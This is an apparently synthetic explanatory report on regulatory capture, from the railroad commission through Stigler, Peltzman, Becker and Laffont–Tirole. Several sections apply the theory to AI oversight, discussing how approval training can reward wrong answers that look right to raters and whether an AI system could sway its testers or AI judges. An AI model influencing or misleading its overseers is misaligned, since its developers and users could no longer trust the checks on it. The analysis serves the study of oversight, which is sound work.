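# Regulatory Capture: Theory, Evidence and What It Implies for the Oversight of AI

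## What regulatory capture means and who the parties are

Regulatory capture is the process by which the people who regulate an industry come to serve that industry instead of the public. Political scientists and economists have written about it since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly about American agencies that set railroad rates, approve drugs, inspect mines or supervise banks. In the last few years, a related worry has arisen about artificial intelligence. Governments have begun to regulate the companies that build AI systems, and those companies lobby like any others. People, and increasingly other programs, also constantly check the systems themselves, and a system that could sway its checkers would be doing something at least a little like capture.

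### What a regulator does and what it knows

A legislature that wants to control an industry usually passes a law in general terms and leaves the rest to an agency. In the United States that agency has often been an independent commission. According to the encyclopedia entry *Regulation of Industry*, such a commission combines the work of all three branches of government. It writes the detailed rules that fill in a broad statute, sits within the executive, and settles disputed cases much as a court would. Its central task is to keep the owners of regulated firms from earning monopoly profits, so it controls prices. It also decides who may enter the business, how safe the service must be and how the firms keep their accounts.

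Economists treat this as a case of delegation, in which a principal gives a task to an agent who acts on its behalf. Laufer (2023), in *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive*, treats Congress as the principal and the agency as its agent, and argues that the arrangement is risky because Congress cannot watch everything the agency does and the two want somewhat different things. Members of Congress must answer to voters, while agency officials are not elected and some may hope for a job in the industry later.

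The agency has the same problem with the firm, because it cannot watch everything the firm does. A railroad knows roughly what it costs to carry a ton of wheat to Chicago, but the commission has to rely on the railroad's books, after the railroad's accountants have decided how to spread the cost of track, engines and clerks over thousands of kinds of freight. Laufer gives the example of a specialized drug that few people outside the company's own chemists and researchers understand well enough to advise on, so the agency ends up asking experts whose interests lie with the firm. Industry experts also tend to have a better idea of what a proposed rule would do in practice. A firm can answer every question truthfully and still benefit because the agency did not know what else to ask.

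### The railroad commission and the first theories

The first theories of capture were based on the oldest federal regulatory commission, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). Congress created it in 1887 to regulate the railroads, under pressure from farmers and shippers who had suffered from exorbitant and discriminatory rates. Five years later Richard Olney, a corporate attorney who would soon become attorney general of the United States, wrote to the railroad president Charles Perkins and advised him not to seek the law's repeal. The courts had already limited the Commission's functions, Olney wrote, so it satisfied the popular demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He predicted that the Commission would lean further toward the railroads' view as it aged and become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people", so the railroads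 would do better to use it.

Scholars have long quoted this letter as evidence that the railroads captured the first national regulator, and it has even been read on the Senate floor. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it is evidence only of what one interested observer expected, not of what the Commission went on to do.

For a quarter of a century, Olney seems to have been wrong. In *The Marasmus of the ICC*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1952) found that until the First World War the Commission's support came mainly from the farmers and shippers who had fought for it, while the railroads and the courts opposed it. In 1906 the farmers and shippers, backed by President Theodore Roosevelt, won it the power to set maximum rates. After the war, this support faded. Shippers lost interest because the Commission had stamped out the worst abuses,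 the growth of the cities had weakened the farm groups, and the new presidents had little taste for restrictive regulation. Huntington argued that an agency needs political allies to protect its budget and powers, and that the railroads were the allies still available.

Huntington's evidence for what followed is more telling than Olney's letter. In 1932 the Commission acknowledged in its annual report that almost nobody wanted truck rates regulated to protect shippers. The demand came chiefly from the railroads, who wanted minimum prices imposed on their new competitors. The Commission still endorsed truck regulation that year, and Congress enacted it in 1935. In 1950 the president proposed to reorganize several commissions along nearly identical lines. Railroad witnesses and their allies dominated the hearings, a Senate committee recommended rejecting only the ICC plan among the four it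 considered, and the full Senate rejected it 66 to 13. (The Senate also rejected the plan for the Federal Communications Commission that day, which Huntington attributed to a wish to appear consistent.) "Marasmus" is a medical term for a slow wasting away, and Huntington thought the Commission was wasting away because it had tied itself to a declining industry and alienated everybody else. He wanted it abolished as an independent agency and its regulatory work divided among three commissions inside the Department of Commerce.

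Marver Bernstein, another political scientist, extended the inquiry from one commission to independent commissions in general in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the book that scholars usually associate with the "life cycle" theory of regulation. Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, describes the theory's steps. A mass reform movement forces regulation on an industry, and at first the new agency serves the movement's members. Once the movement fades, politicians respond to the industry, the one group that still rewards them for their attention, until the agency is working for the firms it was meant to restrain. The theory doesn't require anyone to take a bribe, or even behave badly. Weingast also identified its weak point, which is that the cycle runs in only one direction, whereas some agencies had gone back to serving consumers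 after years of favoring producers.

These early theories had little evidence behind them. A few years after his book, Bernstein complained in *The Regulatory Process* that scholars had rarely studied how regulation affected the regulated firms or consumers. By the time Weingast was writing, economists mostly preferred an account associated with George Stigler, in which an industry seeks regulation for its own benefit from the start.

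The worry about capture is much older than the theories. In *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture*, Novak (2014) dates the capture thesis to soon after the Second World War, but argues that the people who designed the American commissions were always aware of the danger of private influence. In his view, the theorists of the 1950s were wrong to think the founders had overlooked it.

### A definition with three parts

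Writers had used the word "capture" loosely, so Carpenter and Moss gave it a narrower meaning. In their definition, capture happens when a regulated industry, through its own "intent and action", steers regulation away from what serves the public and toward what the industry wants, and does so "consistently or repeatedly". The definition covers both the writing and the enforcement of laws, so an industry can capture a statute before any agency exists. A single bad decision does not qualify, because the diversion must be consistent or repeated.

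The public interest is the hardest part to define. Anyone who alleges capture has to describe what regulation that served the public would have looked like, specifically enough that a critic could prove them wrong. Carpenter and Moss mention two ways of doing this but decline to choose between them. One is to look at what democratic majorities and their representatives repeatedly decide, and the other is to add up costs and benefits as welfare economists do. The choice can determine whether a policy change counts as capture. Suppose voters back a costly safety rule in election after election, and an industry then gets it repealed. The repeal moved policy away from the public interest by the first measure, but may have moved it closer by the second.

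Then there is intent. The industry must have pushed regulation off course knowingly, and must have acted to do it. A rule can end up favoring firms through bureaucratic drift, coincidence or plain error, or as a by-product of a policy that serves the public well. Carpenter and Moss accept that so high a bar will miss some real cases, and they judge that the opposite mistake is far more common. (The requirement becomes awkward when the party under regulation is a machine, since people disagree about whether an AI system can intend anything.)

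Carpenter and Moss use the third term, the regulated industry, as shorthand, because a labor union or an activist group could also twist regulation to its own ends. We can therefore ask about capture even where the regulated party is not an industry.

In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, Wallach calls the definition exceptionally demanding, mainly because the public interest is so hard to identify. That seems right, and it may be a reason to keep the definition, since so many other things are also called capture. The definition does allow for degrees, so capture may be weak or strong. It may also be "corrosive", meaning that it loosens rules instead of using them to shut out competitors.

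### What capture is not

Bribery is easily confused with capture. The Minerals Management Service, the agency in the US Interior Department that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, had documented cases of bribery and excessive gifts. Christopher Carrigan, whose chapter Wallach summarizes, accepts this but doubts that the oil industry had captured the agency. He argues that it put energy production first because there was a broad public consensus that it should. Officials can be corrupt without their corruption explaining the agency's policy. Bernstein's life cycle also shows how policy might shift without any corruption.

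Ordinary lobbying is harder to distinguish from capture, because firms argue their case openly and sometimes have the better case. Susan Webb Yackee studied rules that the Department of Transportation wrote between 2002 and 2005, and inferred capture where an industry had participated heavily and consistently got its way. Wallach replies that her data would look the same if businesses had simply won the argument on the merits. His objection holds under the Carpenter and Moss definition, because Yackee does not say what the public interest required, and without that nobody can measure a departure from it.

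Regulators also fail for reasons other than capture. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, many bank supervisors made decisions that turned out to harm the public, but ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, observes that there was no evidence they did so knowingly or for money. They seem to have believed they were doing good, and the bad outcome alone does not show where that belief came from. American Heritage's *The Regulatory Agencies* says that many early commissions disappointed people because their sponsors had expected too much of them.

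Finally, nearly every rule leaves somebody better off. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration limits cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large firms had paid for the equipment to comply, they stopped asking for changes to the rule, and the economist Kip Viscusi concluded in 1992 that they presumably valued it as a barrier against new competitors. He may be right, but Carpenter and Moss point out that inertia, public support for the rule or the difficulty of changing any American regulation would also explain why the firms stopped asking.

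### How people check AI systems

An AI system of the kind that powers a chatbot is a very large mathematical function that gets its behavior from training on data. Its developers do not write that behavior line by line and cannot yet reliably work it out from the numbers inside the system, so they mostly have to run the system to learn what it will do. AI regulation therefore has a similar information gap between regulator and firm, except that the firm may not know how its own system will behave either.

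Before an AI company releases a system, its staff test whether the system will help with dangerous requests, invent facts, or take actions that nobody authorized. Outside evaluators from government institutes, non-profit organizations or private firms may then run their own tests. They often depend on the company for access to the system and for information about how it was built.

Checking also happens during training, where it changes the system as well as measuring it. In a common method, human raters see two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, that gives any answer a numerical score. A larger gap between two answers' scores means a higher predicted probability that a rater would pick the higher-scoring one. The developer then adjusts the AI system, over many rounds,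 so that its answers earn higher scores. "Approval training" here means this method and any other that trains a system to produce what its raters score highly. Raters can only reward what they can see, so a wrong answer that looks right to them earns the same score as a right one, and training makes answers like it more likely.

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers hand much of the grading to AI judges. An AI judge is a model that receives the request, the answer and often a written list of criteria, and returns a score or a verdict. Developers use them to score answers during training, mark tests, and watch systems at work and flag or block suspicious actions. A judge may come from the same company as the system it grades, or even be a copy of the same model.

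### Two cases and one question

In this report, the overseer is anyone or anything whose job is to check another party, and the regulated party is the firm or system being checked. The principal, as before, is the party on whose behalf the overseer acts.

| Role | An AI company influences a government | An AI system influences whoever checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The public, acting through a legislature | The AI company, and beyond it the users and the public |
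| Overseer | A regulatory agency | Company testers, outside evaluators, human raters, AI judges |
| Regulated party | The AI company | The AI system |

The AI company appears in both columns, as the party being overseen when it deals with a government and as the overseer when it deals with its own system. As overseer, it wants an honest report, and it can retrain, copy or switch off the system, powers that no legislature ever held over a railroad. Real situations can mix the two cases. An outside evaluator might go easy on a system to keep a contract with the company that built it, or because the system's answers misled the evaluator. The published finding could be identical, but the remedies would have little in common, because the influence came from the company in the first example and from the system in the second.

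The left-hand column describes capture in its familiar sense, with a new industry as the regulated party. Firms have, or are thought to have, several ways to influence their regulators: secret payments, the prospect of a job, control of the information the regulator relies on, a shared outlook, and the choice of a lenient overseer over a strict one. The right-hand column is uncertain because it is not clear which of these could also give an AI system influence over the people and programs that check it. They require different things of the party using them. Tempting an inspector with a job requires a job to give and a way to make the offer understood, whereas an overseer can come to depend on information from the regulated party without any deal between them.

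## Stigler's economic theory of regulation

The life-cycle theory left some obvious questions open. An industry strong enough to take over an agency should also have been strong enough to stop Congress from creating it. Nor is it clear why the railroads should have won over the Interstate Commerce Commission when the shippers who paid their rates cared about the outcome too. The legal scholar Richard Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, raised both objections and added that the history sometimes ran in the wrong order. In his reading, the railroads supported the original act of 1887 because it banned a kind of price discrimination that was undermining their cartels, and the later amendments, including the one that let the Commission set maximum rates, were less favorable to them. (He conceded that other groups had backed the act as well, so this doesn't settle who it was for.)

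Posner thought the most promising answer came from George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. Stigler at first believed that regulation mostly did nothing. He and Claire Friedland had looked for evidence that it made electricity cheaper for consumers and found none. Then his doctoral student Sam Peltzman found that federal deposit insurance, which a new bank effectively needed in order to open, had substantially reduced the number of new banks. Peltzman recalled, in a quotation on the economics blog Conversable Economist, that Stigler told him to come back in six months "with the right answer". Peltzman's answer didn't change, and Stigler eventually accepted it.

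In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves, and that it then mainly serves their interests rather than the public's. In his theory, an industry buys the use of government power from a political party. He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought the same theory could explain them.

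### What an industry can get from the state

A government has the lawful power to coerce, which even its most powerful citizen lacks. It can collect taxes and order firms and households to do things they never agreed to. Stigler listed four main ways an industry can profit from this power.

The simplest benefit an industry can seek from the state is a cash subsidy. US domestic airlines received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies through 1968, whether or not they carried any mail. But cash attracts newcomers, who then have to be given a share. Stigler used this to explain why the United States restricted oil imports by quota. He said the quotas cost Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, although the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. Refiners preferred quotas, he argued, because they would have had to split the cash with anyone who built a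 new refinery.

Stigler therefore hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let a single new major carrier start up since its creation in 1938.

An industry may also want the state to discourage substitutes for its product and support complements. Butter producers would like the government to suppress margarine and encourage bread, and airlines lobby for subsidies to airports. Finally, an industry may want the state to fix prices. Keeping newcomers out of trucking would not have been enough to hold rates up, because a licensed firm could add trucks and undercut the others.

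Some industries can gain little from regulation. Nobody could enforce a limit on the supply of domestic servants, or fix the price of used cars when each one is different. Even industries that win favorable regulation don't get quite what a private cartel would choose, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily oil input and the largest only 3.8 percent. Public procedures are also slow and expensive, and they give outsiders a say in industry decisions, such as whether a railroad can abandon an unprofitable line.

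### What politicians want, and why small groups win

Stigler argued that an industry seeking regulation must offer a political party the "votes and resources" it needs to win elections and pay for its organization between them. The resources include campaign contributions, help with fund-raising and jobs for party workers. He also conjectured that legislators collect some of their pay outside politics. He suggested that many are lawyers because any company can hire a congressman's law firm, whereas it would have to bribe a physician. Competition between parties limits what a party can demand, since voters can replace one that becomes too greedy.

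Stigler also had to explain why voters tolerate regulation that harms them more than it benefits the industry, even though they have more votes. His answer was that elections are a crude way to express preferences. A traveler chooses between train and plane each time she travels, but she votes only once every few years, on hundreds of issues at once, most of which hardly affect her. A politician cannot build a career on the support of people who each mildly dislike oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards, but the industries that benefit from those policies will work hard to replace anyone who refuses them.

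Suppose a rule would give each of ten firms an extra $1 million a year and cost each of ten million customers $2. The firms gain $10 million, the customers lose $20 million, and the country is $10 million worse off. Learning about the rule would not be worth a customer's afternoon, even if doing so led to repeal. The economist Anthony Downs had called this sort of ignorance rational.

Customers who do find out about the rule still have to act together, a problem Mancur Olson analyzed in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a campaign for or against the rule costs $500,000. Any one of the firms would come out ahead even if it paid the whole bill. The customers could match it with five cents each, but a customer who keeps her five cents will still get the lower price if the others succeed, and her contribution won't decide whether they do. Economists call a customer who does this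 a free rider. If enough customers reason this way, they won't mount a campaign.

Olson's argument is incomplete, because farmers, barbers and truckers have all obtained favorable regulation despite their large numbers. Posner pointed out that ten firms giving $1,000 each raise no more than 10,000 firms giving $1 each. Large groups also have more votes, and they may need the state more, since they can't collude in private the way ten firms can. There must be some size at which a group is large enough to matter and small enough to organize, but we can't determine it from the theory. Posner called the theory "so spongy that virtually any observations can be reconciled with it", since we can attribute a concentrated industry's protection to ease of organizing and a scattered industry's to its votes. This seems to me the most damaging criticism of the theory, and it makes the tests more important.

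### Truck weights and occupational licenses

Stigler ran two tests of his theory. The first concerned trucks, which were beginning to take freight from the railroads in the early 1930s. Every state limited their size and weight, and the railroads' influence on these limits was sometimes obvious. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

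Stigler compared the truck weight limits in force across states in 1932–33 with three measures. Farmers wanted heavy trucks, so he counted the trucks on farms per 1,000 agricultural workers. Railroads feared trucks most on short journeys, so he used the average distance that freight traveled by rail. The public worried about damage to the roads, so he included the share of state highways with a high-quality surface. He expected states with higher values on each measure to have higher weight limits.

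A state where the average rail haul was 100 miles longer allowed about 2,900 more pounds on a four-wheel truck and about 7,900 more on a six-wheel truck, other things equal. Together the three variables accounted for half of the variation in the four-wheel limits and about a quarter of the variation in the six-wheel limits. The effect of road quality on the six-wheel limits was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, although Stigler described all three variables as statistically significant.

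The railroads may not explain the result. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, repeat an alternative explanation from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Thinly populated states have longer rail hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits.

Stigler's second test was about occupational licensing, which keeps out newcomers by making it a crime to practice without a license. He recorded the year each state first regulated entry to each of eleven occupations, from physicians to beauticians. If occupations obtain licensing through political strength, it should have come earlier in states where the occupation was a larger part of the labor force, and where more of its members lived in big cities and could organize more easily.

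The results were weak, as he admitted. He tested two variables for each of eleven occupations, and only nine of the 22 estimates were statistically significant, although all nine had the sign his theory predicted. The two variables explained less than 1 percent of the variation between states for embalmers and about a third for veterinarians, the best case. When he pooled the occupations, living in cities mattered but the size of the occupation did not. Poor data were part of the problem. For example, fourteen states licensed barbers by 1910, but he used the number of barbers in 1930.

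Stigler also compared licensed and unlicensed professions in 1960. Members of the licensed professions earned more and were less likely to work for businesses, which would have had a reason to resist paying licensed rates. He claimed only "a modicum" of support from this, and I would not claim more. Licensing might also have come first where patients and clients most needed protection from quacks, perhaps in big cities full of strangers. Later researchers have revisited both tests with better data.

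### Peltzman's compromise price

In Stigler's account, the industry usually wins, although it has to accept some irritations. Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, names his own 1976 article and a 1983 article by Gary Becker as the major developments of the theory after Stigler. In the 1976 article, *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, the politician wants support from consumers as well as the industry, and sets the price that wins the most support overall.

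Peltzman wrote the politician's support as a function M(p, π), where p is the price and π is the industry's profit. Support falls when the price rises, because consumers resent it, and rises with profit, because the industry benefits. The politician raises the price until the support lost from another small increase equals the support gained from the extra profit. At the monopoly price, a small increase brings in no extra profit, so it would lose consumers' support without gaining any from the industry. The politician must therefore stop somewhere below that price. At the competitive price, profit is zero and rises quickly as the price increases, so the politician will usually gain support by setting the price somewhat higher.

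A simplified case makes this easier to see. Let buyers demand 100 − p units at price p, and let each unit cost 20 to produce. Competition would push the price down to 20, while a monopolist would charge 60. Profit is (p − 20)(100 − p). Consumer surplus, the amount by which buyers value the product above what they pay for it, is (100 − p)²/2. Suppose the politician gives consumer surplus a weight of 1 and profit a weight of w, and so maximizes

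(100 − p)²/2 + w(p − 20)(100 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives −(100 − p) + w(120 − 2p) = 0, and therefore

p = (120w − 100)/(2w − 1).

| Weight on profit (w) | Price | Consumer surplus | Profit | Lost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 200 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 1,422 | 1,422 | 356 |
| 5 | 55.6 | 988 | 1,580 | 632 |
| Without limit | 60 | 800 | 1,600 | 800 |

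A politician who cares equally about both sides leaves the price at cost. One who values a dollar of profit twice as much as a dollar to consumers sets it at about 46.7, and one who values profit five times as much still sets it below 60. Cutting the price from 60 to 59 costs the firm 1 in profit and gives consumers 40.5, so almost any politician would do it. Raising it from 20 to 21 costs consumers 79.5 and gives the firm 79, so a politician who favors the firm even slightly would raise it.

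This also suggests why regulated industries seemed to be either very fragmented, like farming, or very concentrated, like local telephone service. The pattern puzzled Posner, who expected industries in between to be best placed to get regulation. If the politician's preferred price is 46.7 and the market price is already close to it, the politician gains little support by stepping in. The politician gains much more when the market price is 20 or 60.

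By the same logic, we can infer little about whom price regulation favors from the fact that it exists. A commission that cuts a monopolist's price from 60 to 46.7 helps consumers a good deal, but the firm still does far better than it would under competition.

### Becker's competition among groups

Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, shifted attention from the politician to the pressure groups. One group presses for a subsidy while another opposes the tax that pays for it. The outcome depends on the size of each group, how efficiently it produces pressure, how much effect a little more pressure has, and the deadweight cost, which is the amount taxpayers lose beyond what the subsidized group gains.

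Raising the price from 20 to 40 in the example takes 1,400 from consumers and gives the firm 1,200. Raising it again, from 40 to 60, takes another 1,000 from consumers but gives the firm only 400. As the price rises, the firm gains less from each further increase and consumers lose more for each dollar it gains, so consumers should press harder against an increase relative to the firm's pressure for it. Wasteful favors should therefore be harder to obtain than efficient ones. A policy that corrects a real market failure should be easier still to obtain, because the winners gain enough to exert more pressure than the losers. Becker thought this reconciled the old view that governments correct market failures with Stigler's view that they favor the powerful.

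Becker's idea is attractive, but I am not sure how much of it is true. Stigler's oil refiners had chosen the wasteful method on purpose. *Inefficient Redistribution*, an article in the American Political Science Review, offers another reason to do so. In its example, farmers might prefer price supports to a cheaper form of aid because price supports keep people in farming, and the farmers need those people's votes to keep the aid coming. There is also little direct evidence that groups respond to one another as Becker supposed. In *Do interest groups compete?*, Ando studied pressure for and against additions to the US endangered species list. Her results indicated that the groups responded to costs and benefits, but did not support the hypothesis that they competed strategically.

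### Problems with the premises

In Stigler's theory, an industry buys regulation from a political party, but an agency usually does the regulating. Carrigan and Coglianese object that he made little effort to distinguish the party from the agency, although the two face different incentives. Both of his tests concern rules that states adopted, and neither covers how officials enforced them. He seems to have assumed that the officials would follow the politicians. He wrote that criticizing the Interstate Commerce Commission for favoring the railroads was like criticizing a grocery chain for selling groceries, and that nothing would change without changes to the Commission's political support and to how commissioners were rewarded.

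Posner partly filled a gap in Stigler's theory by explaining why an agency would carry out a bargain between legislators and an industry. Agencies must ask the legislature for money every year and judges need not, so legislators who wanted the bargain to last would have an agency enforce it rather than the courts. But agency officials don't stand for election, so a firm that wants one to go easy on it against the legislature's wishes has to offer something other than votes. The theory explains little about what that would be or how the legislature would fail to notice.

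Stigler also tended to infer that whoever benefited from a rule had obtained it, which is risky. This reasoning fits the years after 1971 especially poorly, because industries fought hard against the new environmental, workplace and consumer safety laws and lost.

Peltzman now accepts only half of Stigler's original claim, as he explains in an essay for Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, *George Stigler 50 Years Later*. He thinks industries often, perhaps usually, resist the creation of regulation, but nearly always play a large part in running it once it exists. He also recalls working in 1971, on the staff of President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers, on a plan to let trucks and railroads compete more freely. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, called a meeting and killed the plan, because most members had a few truckers and a local branch of the truckers' union in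 their districts and the lobbying had frightened them. Stigler would have predicted this. But four years later, as president, Ford made trucking deregulation a priority, and within another five years Congress had enacted everything in the 1971 plan. Peltzman attributes the change to inflation, which had made falling prices politically valuable, and to the bankrupt railroads, which were costing the government billions. This may well be right, but it is an explanation made in hindsight.

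### A regulated party without votes or money

Most of this does not apply to an AI system and the people who check it. Stigler's buyer of regulation offers votes and resources, and an AI system has neither. The company that sells the system has plenty of money, and the theory applies to that company's dealings with governments about as well as it does to an airline's. The overseers do not depend on the system's support to keep their positions. In the worked example, w rises above 1 only because the firm can reward the politician for favoring it. Without the reward, the price stays at 20. Posner did describe a kind of politics in which groups obtain favorable laws without votes or money, by threatening violence, strikes or disorder, but it still requires somebody who can make a credible threat.

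The difference in attention may carry over to AI training. A voter ignores oil quotas because learning about them takes more effort than it is worth to her. Similarly, a rater may have only a few minutes for each of several hundred answers. Checking one citation properly might use up the time for ten answers, and she gains almost nothing by catching a mistake. Training a model on her approval then makes such mistakes more likely. This can happen without anyone raising $500,000 or persuading others to contribute.

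Even so, the AI company has far more at stake than a customer who loses $2, because it may lose a great deal if it trusts a bad system. As a single organization, it can also pay for closer checking without waiting for ten million others to contribute. Its users are much more like Stigler's consumers, since each sees only a few answers and has little reason to investigate any of them.

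## Capture as a secret agreement between supervisor and firm

Stigler's theory did not explain how an agency could favor a firm against the legislature's wishes. The French economist Jean Tirole offered an explanation in the 1980s, partly with his colleague Jean-Jacques Laffont. In their account the agency knows something the legislature doesn't, and the firm would secretly pay it to keep quiet. When Tirole won the Nobel prize in economics in 2014, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences counted this treatment of capture among the most significant advances in his work on regulation (*Jean Tirole*, 2014).

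### Three levels and a hidden payment

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) studied organizations with three levels: an agent who does the productive work, a supervisor who watches the agent, and a principal who sees less than the supervisor does. One of his examples is a contractor, a defense department and a government; another is a waiter, a maître d' and a restaurant owner.

If no payments are hidden, the principal can learn everything the supervisor knows by paying him a flat wage, since he then gains nothing by lying. Hidden payments ruin this arrangement. Suppose an engineer inspects a sample of a worker's output and reports how many pieces are faulty. The principal would like to pay less when the sample is bad, but then the engineer and the worker do better by reporting few faults and sharing the money. No reward could get an honest count in this example, so the principal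 might as well not hire an engineer. Tirole called the case extreme. If the principal can later observe some result that depends on the quality of the work, she can tie the engineer's pay to that instead.

Tirole supported his claim that supervisors side with the people they supervise by citing the sociologist Michel Crozier, who had studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found it very hard to get information from foremen about their own shops, because they usually took the workers' side. But he also thought that common sense, and even the general interest, often led supervisors to falsify their reports. His findings are evidence that supervisors distort reports, but don't show that anyone paid supervisors to do so.

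### What the firm gains from silence

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) applied the idea to regulation, with Congress as the principal, an agency as the supervisor and a monopoly as the firm. Congress pays the firm's costs plus a fee. It can see the unit cost, β − e, but not β, which depends on the firm's technology, or e, the effort its managers put into cutting costs. A firm with a unit cost of 7 may have poor technology and hard-working managers, or good technology and managers who make little effort.

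Managers dislike effort, so the fee has to compensate them for it. Suppose that effort e costs them e²/2, and that β is 12 for a high-cost firm and 10 for a low-cost firm. If Congress asks the high-cost firm for an effort of 5, the unit cost comes to 7 and the fee must be 12.5. A low-cost firm could reach the same unit cost with an effort of only 3, which costs its managers 4.5. By posing as a high-cost firm it would collect the 12.5 and keep 8. For any level of effort, with a cost gap of 2, the gain is

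Φ(e) = e²/2 − (e − 2)²/2 = 2e − 2.

Here e is the effort that Congress asks of the high-cost firm, although the low-cost firm is the one that gains. The more effort Congress asks of a high-cost firm, the larger the fee, and the more a low-cost firm can make by imitating it. Congress can offer the low-cost firm its own contract, but that contract must leave the firm the same 8, or it will keep pretending to have high costs. The 8 is a rent, since the firm would have taken part without it.

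Congress therefore relies on an agency with the time and expertise to investigate. Sometimes the agency finds proof of the firm's technology, and sometimes it finds nothing. Laffont and Tirole assume that the proof is hard information, meaning that the agency can hide it by claiming to have found nothing but cannot forge it. If the agency proves that the firm has low costs, Congress cuts the fee to the cost of the managers' effort, and the firm loses its rent of 8. That rent is the firm's stake in the agency's silence. A high-cost firm has no stake, because it earns no rent whatever the agency reports.

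### The price of an honest report

The firm can offer the agency a side transfer. Laffont and Tirole thought cash bribes were possible but uncommon. They considered the hope of a later job more widespread, and also listed friendships, campaign money for politicians with influence over the agency, and the firm's silence about the agency's failings. Some gifts were legal under a US Defense Department directive, which let officials accept gratuities that were part of a "customary exchange of social amenities" between friends and relatives.

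Most of these favors are worth less to the official than they cost the firm. An expensive dinner is less useful to the official than the money spent on it, and anything illegal carries a risk of punishment. Laffont and Tirole represent this loss with a single number, the transfer cost λf. Giving the agency a benefit worth $1 costs the firm $(1 + λf). If λf is 1, a firm that gives up its whole stake of 8 can deliver a benefit worth only 4.

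Congress can outbid the firm by rewarding the agency for evidence. Write s₁ for the agency's income when it proves that the firm is a low-cost one, and s₀ for its income when it reports nothing. Hiding the evidence loses the agency s₁ − s₀, and the firm would have to spend (1 + λf) times that to make up the loss. The firm has no profitable offer to make if

(1 + λf)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ(e), or equivalently, reward ≥ stake / (1 + λf).

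With a stake of 8 and a transfer cost of 1, the reward must be at least 4. Congress can also reduce the stake. If it asks the high-cost firm for an effort of 4 instead of 5, the stake falls to 6 and the minimum reward to 3.

*Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (2020) gives a similar rule for monitors who check one another in a chain. A monitor must earn more by exposing wrongdoing than the wrongdoer loses by being exposed, because otherwise the two can find a payment that leaves both better off. This is in effect Laffont and Tirole's condition with a transfer cost of zero.

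### The cost of bribes that nobody pays

Laffont and Tirole show that, as long as the evidence is hard, Congress does best to prevent bribes entirely. Part of any bribe is lost in the transfer, and Congress could pay the agency the same amount without that loss. So in their model the agency always reports truthfully and no bribe changes hands, although the threat of bribery is still expensive for Congress.

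The rest of the example shows how expensive. Suppose that Congress needs 6 units, that the firm is equally likely to be either type, and that the agency finds proof two times in three. Suppose also that each $1 of tax costs the public an extra $1 in lost economic activity. This figure is deliberately high, to keep the numbers round. Laffont and Tirole mention estimates of about 30 cents for the United States. If Congress always knew the technology, it would ask for an effort of 6, because any more would cost the managers more than it saved on the 6 units. The last two columns give the average loss to society compared with that ideal.

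| Effort asked of high-cost firm | Stake | Reward needed if agency is open to bribes | Loss with honest agency | Loss with agency open to bribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 5 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 1.50 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2.17 | 2.83 |

In the row for an effort of 5, the firm has high costs and the agency finds nothing one time in six. The managers then work less than they should, which wastes 0.5, or 1 after the cost of taxation. Also one time in six, the firm has low costs and the agency finds nothing, so the firm keeps its 8, and raising that money costs the public another 8. Averaged over all cases, these two losses come to 1.50. An agency open to bribes must also be paid its reward of 4 whenever it proves low costs, which happens one time in three, and raising this money adds 1.33.

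Congress would choose an effort of 5 with an honest agency and 4 with one open to bribes. The loss rises from 1.50 to 2.67 even though the agency hides nothing and the firm pays no bribe. Laffont and Tirole compared visible attempts at capture to the tip of an iceberg, and the precautions against it to the larger part under the water. An investigator would find no corruption here, but she would find that the firm had undemanding cost targets. She might well blame them on capture, although Congress had chosen them to prevent it.

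Being able to bribe the agency doesn't help the firm, either. When the agency finds nothing, a low-cost firm keeps 8 if Congress trusts the agency but only 6 if it doesn't. Laffont and Tirole concluded that an interest group's own power may hurt it, which is hard to reconcile with Stigler's view that industries buy what they want.

### Shrinking the stake

Laffont and Tirole (1991), in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, list the reduction of stakes first among their results. Reducing the stakes also weakens the firm's incentive to cut costs. Under a fixed-price contract, a firm keeps every dollar it saves, so it works hard, but a firm with good technology also makes a great deal of money without working hard. Under a cost-plus contract, the government refunds whatever the firm spends and adds a fee, so managers have little reason to economize and good technology earns them little. Laffont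 and Tirole predict that the threat of capture will push contracts some way toward cost-plus.

Governments' frequent use of contracts and rules of this kind is weak evidence for the prediction. In the example, even an honest agency leads Congress to lower its demands from 6 to 5. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also describes the older limits on a firm's rate of return as rules of thumb with no theoretical justification.

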